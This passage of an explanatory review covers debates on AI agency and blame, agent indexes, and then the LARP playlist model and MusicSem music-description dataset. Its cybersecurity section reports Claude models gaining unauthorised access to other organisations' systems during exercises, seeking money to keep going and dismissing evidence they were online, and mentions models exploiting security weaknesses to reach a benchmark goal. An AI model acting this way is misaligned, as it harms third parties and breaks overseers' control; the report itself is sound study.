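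Some critics still reject the word "agentic". In *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), Fenoglio argues that agentic AI is a myth that hides human accountability, because people set a system's objectives, permissions and stopping conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had exploited security weaknesses to reach a benchmark goal. Fenoglio calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues similarly that AI systems get their purposes from outside and that their results come mainly from design decisions.

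Much of this dispute is about vocabulary, since Fenoglio accepts that software can act too fast for people to control it in real time, and Chan and colleagues accept that people remain accountable. The practical question is whether treating systems as agents changes whom people blame.

Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested part of this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. Participants rated separately how much the user and the AI were to blame, from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the average was 87 for the user and 47 for the AI. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the user's average fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. In the 2023 paper's terms, the second request was more underspecified. The scores changed almost no further when the AI also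 chose the goal.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm and rated the user as less responsible than before, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. So greater agency seems to reduce blame for users more than for developers. But the developer in the story had either skipped security tests or ignored their results, and people might be more forgiving of a careful one. The experiments also varied what the AI did, not whether anyone called it an agent, so they can't show whether the label itself shifts blame.

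### Later accounts of AI agency

Casper and colleagues used the four characteristics to choose systems for their index, excluding those without meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o. Of the indexed systems, 19.4% had a public safety policy, and fewer than 10% had published results from outside safety evaluations. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on the subject, also draws on the 2023 paper.

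The index's next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), replaced the list with requirements for autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality, citing Chan and colleagues alongside later work. It also set more concrete tests, such as requiring an agent to make at least three tool calls on its own and to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them. Developers had published little more safety information about the 30 selected agents than about the earlier group, and nothing for 135 of 240 safety-related entries.

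Much of the new list rearranges the old one. Environmental interaction is close to directness of impact, goal complexity includes long-term planning, and generality includes coping with underspecified instructions. But the new list counts generality as part of agency. Chan and colleagues had treated it as separate, expecting systems that handle many kinds of task to be more useful regardless of how agentic they were. On their account, a narrow system that runs a power grid unsupervised could be highly agentic. Staufer and colleagues would exclude such a system, which makes more sense for a catalogue of general-purpose products than for a list of dangers.

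Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer scales closer to what a regulatory threshold would need. They grade autonomy from 0 to 5, with people still making the critical decisions at level 3, and similarly grade goal complexity and efficacy. Efficacy combines the strength of a system's effects with the kind of environment it acts in, which may be simulated, physical or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through people. An agent that alters live computer systems over the internet fits none of these environments neatly, since it needs no human intermediary and handles no physical object, though the older idea of directness of impact covers it easily.

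### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases of this kind, in which its Claude AI models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

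All four characteristics were present to a high degree. The models had the goal of retrieving a piece of secret information but were not told which systems they could search. They acted on real systems without human turns in between, pursued the assigned task persistently, and worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours in each run.

In the most serious case, the model looked for money to pay for something it needed to continue. This fits the 2023 paper's description of an instrumental goal and is stronger evidence than the expressed desires the authors had to rely on. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between models and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents support the paper's concern about harmful methods more than its concern about systems gaining power over people.

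Anthropic identified two problems besides agency: recklessness, and biased reasoning that led the models to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. In a simulated version of the most serious incident, the original model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to the real world, but the models faced the same task with the same freedom to act, so the difference must come from something the four characteristics don't cover.

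Responsibility is easier to assign. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also at fault. Both findings fit Chan and colleagues' 2023 position that people can be responsible for a system they don't fully control. Anthropic was judging its own products, though it has signed an agreement for an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

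The incidents also show a danger in the paper's advice to experiment before release, because here the experiments themselves caused the harm. The paper's warning against trusting a clean test result was sound, since Anthropic's earlier pre-release checks had given no sign of misbehaviour this severe.

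## The LARP playlist model and the MusicSem dataset

LARP is for songs that have no listeners yet, unlike BOOST, which tries to help songs with few. Salganik and four co-authors presented it in August 2024 at KDD, a leading conference on data mining. LARP uses the recording and its label information, which a service has on the day a song is uploaded. MusicSem grew out of the same project, because Salganik wanted to replace the label information with the words listeners use when they talk about music.

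### Three stages of contrastive learning

LARP takes a ten-second clip of each song and a one-sentence caption giving the title, artist and album. One neural network turns the clip into an embedding and another does the same for the caption. At first the two networks' embeddings are not aligned, so those for a song's audio and its caption may lie far apart. Contrastive learning trains the networks on matching and mismatched pairs, pulling the embeddings of each matching pair together and pushing the others apart.

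Salganik explained the stages to Data Skeptic with two Coldplay songs, "Viva la Vida" and "Yellow". In the first stage, the model learns to match the audio of "Viva la Vida" with its own caption rather than with other songs' captions. The probability it gives to the right caption is

*p* = e^(*s*(*a*, *t*)/*τ*) / Σ e^(*s*(*a*, *t′*)/*τ*)

where *s* is the similarity of two embeddings, *a* is the clip, *t* is its own caption, and the sum runs over the right caption and all the wrong ones (*t′* stands for each in turn). The constant *τ* is 0.07, and the loss is −ln *p*. Suppose there is only one wrong caption, and the clip has a similarity of 0.6 to the right one and 0.5 to the wrong one. Then *p* is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If the similarities were the other way round, *p* would be 0.19 and the loss 1.64. In practice the wrong captions come from a store of up to 57,600 recent embeddings,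 and the model also learns the reverse task of matching a caption to its clip.

The second stage adds "Yellow". Because it shares a playlist with "Viva la Vida", the model learns to match the audio of each song with the caption of the other. In the third stage, the model matches "Viva la Vida" with the whole playlist, perhaps one called "Songs by Coldplay". Averaging the playlist's other songs would let one odd choice distort the result, so Salganik and colleagues added an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each song. Each stage keeps the losses from the stages before it.

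After training, the system represents each song by the average of its audio and caption embeddings. Like BOOST, it then recommends the songs closest to the playlist's average.

### Results on songs without a listening history

The LARP team used the same two sources as BOOST, the Million Playlist Dataset and Last.fm, and treated each Last.fm user's listening as one long playlist. No song or playlist in the test data had appeared in training. The tests covered 100 playlists with 6,978 songs and 1,000 Last.fm users with 17,439 songs.

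The table shows recall for ten and forty recommendations (recall@10 and recall@40), rather than the 100 used to test BOOST. All the models used a simple nearest-neighbour search. The chance row is ten or forty divided by the number of songs in the test set.

| Model | What it learns from | Playlists, recall@10 | Playlists, recall@40 | Last.fm, recall@10 | Last.fm, recall@40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
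| Chance | – | 0.0014 | 0.0057 | 0.0006 | 0.0023 |
| Jukebox | Audio | 0.0012 | 0.0055 | 0.0005 | 0.0021 |
| MULE | Audio | 0.0156 | 0.0457 | 0.0036 | 0.0121 |
| CO-Playlist | Audio and playlists | 0.0012 | 0.0067 | 0.0008 | 0.0024 |
| CLAP, as released | Audio and text | 0.0020 | 0.0065 | 0.0013 | 0.0038 |
| CLAP, fine-tuned | Audio and text | 0.0217 | 0.0682 | 0.0033 | 0.0132 |
| LARP | Audio, text and playlists | 0.0406 | 0.1306 | 0.0137 | 0.0389 |

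The scores look low partly because the playlists average 98 songs, so even ten correct suggestions would recover only a fraction of the hidden songs. LARP still scored highest in every comparison. With ten suggestions, it found almost twice as many hidden songs as fine-tuned CLAP on playlists and nearly four times as many as MULE on Last.fm.

However, two of the rival models, Jukebox and CO-Playlist, did about as well as random selection. Salganik and colleagues take LARP's lead over CO-Playlist, which also learns from shared playlists, as a sign that LARP learns from them in a better way. But a playlist model that performs at chance was probably poorly suited to this test or set up incorrectly, so beating it is weak evidence that LARP's method is better. The stronger competitors are MULE and fine-tuned CLAP. MULE comes closer to LARP when both use a more complex recommender called CLCRec,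 which raises MULE's recall@10 on playlists to 0.0294 but barely changes LARP's, from 0.0406 to 0.0416. The researchers reasonably see LARP's flat score as a strength, because it means that good embeddings make a complicated recommender unnecessary.

Most of the benefit of learning from playlists came from the second stage. Recall@10 on playlists was 0.0256 after the first stage, 0.0373 after the second and 0.0406 after the third. On Last.fm, the third stage lowered recall slightly, from 0.0141 to 0.0137, perhaps because a person's whole listening history has no single theme. When trained only on playlists, LARP scored 0.0102 on Last.fm, still well ahead of MULE and CLAP.

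In the Coldplay example, both captions contain the word "Coldplay", so the model could link the songs by name without using the audio. When the researchers tested LARP's two starting networks separately, the text network scored 0.0075 on playlists, about five times chance, and the audio network scored 0.0012. Artist names are legitimate information, but the name of a songwriter uploading a first record is almost useless to the model, and Salganik is most concerned about such musicians. The researchers separated training and test songs but don't report separating artists, so many of the test songs may have been by artists in the training data. They also didn't measure how often LARP recommended obscure music, so its effect on popularity bias is unknown.

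Other researchers could check this, because Salganik and colleagues have released the code and trained models, though legal restrictions kept them from sharing the audio.

### Five ways to describe a song

A model can't determine from a song's title and album name what the song is good for. Salganik and colleagues imagine two requests for a ballad with guitar, piano and a male singer, one for church and one for a psychedelic experience. The listener expects different music in each case, even though the instruments are the same.

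MusicSem contains 32,493 pairs of audio and text, covering 11,842 songs by 4,430 artists. The text comes from Reddit, where people discuss music without instructions from a researcher. The team read discussions and sorted what people wrote into five kinds of description. The table's last two columns compare how many entries contain each kind in MusicSem and MusicCaps, a widely used set of 5,521 clips described by professional musicians.

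| Kind | What it covers | Example | MusicCaps | MusicSem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | The music itself | A filter on the vocals in the chorus | 100% | 100% |
| Contextual | Comparison with other music | A mix of Ariana Grande and Dua Lipa | 6% | 77% |
| Situational | Where or when somebody listens | On the way to quitting a corporate job | 41% | 48% |
| Atmospheric | Feelings and moods | Like a warm hug | 57% | 64% |
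| Metadata | Facts about the song or artist | A 2013 deluxe edition with bonus tracks | 28% | 64% |

MusicSem's main advantage is in comparisons and background facts. Salganik talks most about feelings and situations, but the share of entries covering those is only slightly higher in MusicSem. It has nearly six times as many entries, though, and often includes several opinions of one song. For instance, one Reddit user found David Bowie's "Wishful Beginnings" flat and uninteresting, while another praised its layering. Such disagreement could help a system learn that two people want different things from the same track.

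MusicSem has the biases of its source, Reddit. All the posts are in English and come from five communities that lean towards rock, electronic and pop music, and Reddit users are disproportionately young and Western. A few songs also get most of the mentions. A model trained on the dataset would therefore learn most about music that is already popular, which is the problem Salganik set out to solve.

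### From Reddit posts to captions

The researchers collected posts from 2008 to 2022 and gave each post's title and body to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, which listed the songs and artists mentioned and extracted phrases for each of the five kinds of description. The team discarded a song if less than 75% of its name and artist matched the text of the post, then searched for the rest on Spotify. Salganik told Data Skeptic that if they couldn't find a song, the model had probably made it up. The team downloaded the audio for the remaining songs, and GPT-4o turned the phrases into sentences. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, compared the sentences with the phrases, and the team removed any entry it flagged. People, including two trained musicians, also checked the results.

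Claude never saw the original post, so it could catch errors in the rewriting but not in the extraction. The paper's illustration of the process contains a rewriting error. A Reddit user writes that the lyrics of "Handwritten" by the Gaslight Anthem spoke to them after a break-up. The finished caption, marked as verified, also praises the song's riffs, which appear in neither the post nor the extracted phrases. Salganik said in the interview that GPT-4o had to copy passages without rephrasing them, but the example the team gave it to imitate lists feelings, such as vulnerability, that are missing from the sample post.

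Matching descriptions to songs is even harder. The average post names more than ten songs, and a remark may apply to one of them or to all. A name like "Boston" can refer to a band, an album or a song. Salganik and colleagues acknowledge that even the musicians on the team often couldn't work out what a post meant unless they already knew the music, and that the team has no reliable way to interpret posts at scale. They released the original posts so that others can redo the extraction with better tools.

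### Privacy and copyright

Posts about music can be very personal. One that moved Salganik described listening to a song while the writer's girlfriend had chemotherapy. The team chose Reddit partly because its users write under pseudonyms, and left out anything after 2022 because recent posts might feel too personal. They removed usernames, account numbers and profile links, and two team members read every post to take out names, addresses and other identifying details.

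The main remaining risk is that someone could paste a sentence from an original post into a search engine and find the writer's account, along with that person's other posts. Salganik and colleagues accept that some posts are searchable, but argue that the dataset adds no traceability beyond what Reddit already allows. That argument holds only while a post stays online, because copies of the dataset will still contain the post if its writer deletes it. The researchers relied on Reddit's terms of service for permission because they considered it infeasible to ask each writer.

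For copyright reasons, the release contains song titles, artist names and Spotify identifiers but no audio. Users have to obtain the recordings legally themselves.

### The altered-caption test

To show why the field needed such a dataset, the team tested whether existing models respond to all five kinds of description. Trained musicians took 50 captions from MusicCaps and changed one kind of content at a time, such as replacing church with a psychedelic experience. The researchers then compared each retrieval model's top ten songs before and after the change, scoring the difference from 0 (the same ten songs) to 1 (ten different songs).

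| Model | Descriptive | Atmospheric | Situational | Metadata | Contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARP | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.0 | 0.56 |
| CLAP | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| ImageBind | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| CLaMP3 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

LARP barely responded to changes of mood and situation, which makes sense because its training captions contained only names. Its score of zero for metadata is more surprising, since names are metadata. The category also includes release dates, chart positions and other facts absent from LARP's training data, which may explain the score.

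The sample is small, with fewer than 50 captions for most columns, because the musicians could change only what a caption already contained. Only 6% of MusicCaps captions include a comparison with other music, so the contextual scores may depend on a few examples. The researchers don't report how many captions they changed for each kind.

A higher score is also not always better. Swapping a piano for a drum machine should change the results a lot, while changing a release date perhaps shouldn't. The test measures how many songs change but not whether the new ones fit the new caption, so a model whose results changed drastically with every change of wording would score very well.

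This problem is worse for the models that generate music, which the team tested by measuring how much the output changed. These models usually involve chance, so the same caption can produce different music each time. MusicGen, for example, picks each step at random from up to 250 options. Stable Audio had the highest scores, between 0.67 and 0.74 for every kind of change, and Salganik and colleagues treat this as strong performance. But they report no control in which a model received the same caption twice, and they don't say whether they fixed the random settings, so it's unclear how much of Stable Audio's score comes from sensitivity to the caption. The retrieval scores are more reliable, because a search with fixed embeddings returns the same songs for the same text.

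### Finding, describing and generating music

The team also used MusicSem to test whether models could find the right song from a description, on 480 human-checked entries. The table gives the percentage of descriptions for which the right song was among the top ten.

| Model | MusicCaps | Song Describer | MusicSem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.36 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| LARP | 0.98 | 2.62 | 3.07 |
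| CLAP | 22.60 | 27.67 | 9.84 |
| ImageBind | 14.91 | 20.71 | 11.07 |
| CLaMP3 | 13.65 | 38.61 | 26.84 |

LARP, which can extend a playlist, did barely better than chance on MusicSem and cannot yet find a song from a listener's own description of it.

CLAP, ImageBind and CLaMP3 all did worse on MusicSem than on Song Describer, a smaller set of captions by volunteers, even though MusicSem gave them fewer songs to choose from. Salganik and colleagues conclude that MusicSem's language is probably richer and harder. Some of the difficulty may instead come from descriptions attached to the wrong song, or from remarks that could fit thousands of songs. For example, nobody could identify a track from the fact that someone heard it the summer a relationship ended, yet the test accepts only one answer. *IncompeBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, criticises MusicCaps for lacking graded relevance, meaning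 credit that varies with how well a song fits the description. MusicSem's retrieval test also lacks it.

In a second task, three models wrote descriptions of songs. Almost none of their captions compared a song with other music, though 17% of the human-checked captions in the test set did. The share across the whole dataset is 77%, so the test set contains relatively little of what makes MusicSem distinctive. One model, LP-MusicCaps, included a mood in 78% of its captions and a situation in 42%, both above the human-checked rates. These figures contradict the researchers' statement that only a small fraction of the generated text captured moods or situations. The captions could also be inaccurate. For a techno track by The Future Sound of London, all three models got facts wrong, and one described a rock song with heavy guitar riffs.

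The third task was generating music from text. Mureka, a commercial system, produced the most realistic audio by the usual measures but scored lowest on matching the MusicSem descriptions. That score comes from CLAP, which responded weakly to changes in anything but the musical description, so it is a poor measure of whether a song captures a mood. The team calls for better measures.

### A model trained on MusicSem

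Salganik and colleagues tried to improve one model, CLAP, by fine-tuning it on MusicSem. The share of descriptions for which it found the right song in its top ten rose from 9.84% to 17.42%. Its sensitivity to contextual changes rose from 0.29 to 0.43 and to situational changes from 0.32 to 0.41, with smaller gains for other kinds of change. CLaMP3, which was not trained on MusicSem, still did much better.

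The improvement is encouraging but may be smaller than it appears. Each song is discussed in about three posts on average, and the team split the training and test data by entry. Unless they also removed other posts about the test songs from the training data, CLAP could have trained on the same recordings it later had to find. The LARP experiments prevented this by using different songs for training and testing. The researchers also tested the fine-tuned model only on MusicSem, so it may have learned how Reddit users write rather than how people in general describe music. They call the result preliminary and plan a fuller study.

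### Publication and use

The team presented early versions of MusicSem in 2025, as a late-breaking demonstration at ISMIR, the main conference on music information retrieval, and at a NeurIPS workshop on AI for music. Neither appeared in formal proceedings. Salganik and colleagues posted the full paper as a preprint on 19 February 2026, without naming a journal or conference. The dataset is free to download. On its website, the team gives an older figure of more than 40,000 pairs and calls them human-annotated, although GPT-4o did the extraction and people checked it.

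There is no clear public evidence that other groups have used MusicSem, and it already competes with a larger dataset. *AllMusicCaps* (2026) introduced 245,346 captions drawn from album reviews and used them, with existing datasets, to train a version of CLAP that scored highest at finding music from text. Critics write those reviews, though, so MusicSem may still be the better source for how ordinary listeners talk about music.

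### Plans for conversational recommendation

Salganik described LARP to Data Skeptic as a first step towards a recommender that people can talk to. A listener who liked the bass in a song could ask for songs with similar bass, and then for something "boopier". She would also like a system to recognise expertise, since a guitarist and a casual listener may mean different things by "rock". She suggested comparing Reddit communities for producers with those for amateurs.

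The obstacle is a lack of data. Salganik said she knew of only one small set of such conversations, and it dealt mostly with genres and artists. She hopes to use MusicSem to simulate conversations in which a language model asks more searching questions, such as how the listener is feeling. Simulation would produce plenty of dialogue but not real people's reactions to real recommendations, which MusicSem also lacks because it uses only the posts that start discussions, not the replies.

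Another group has since used Reddit for the same purpose. *Reddit2Deezer* (2026) presents a dataset for conversational music recommendation based on real discussions, and notes that an earlier collection was limited in size because it relied on paid annotators. Salganik has not yet published a conversational system or tested one with listeners.
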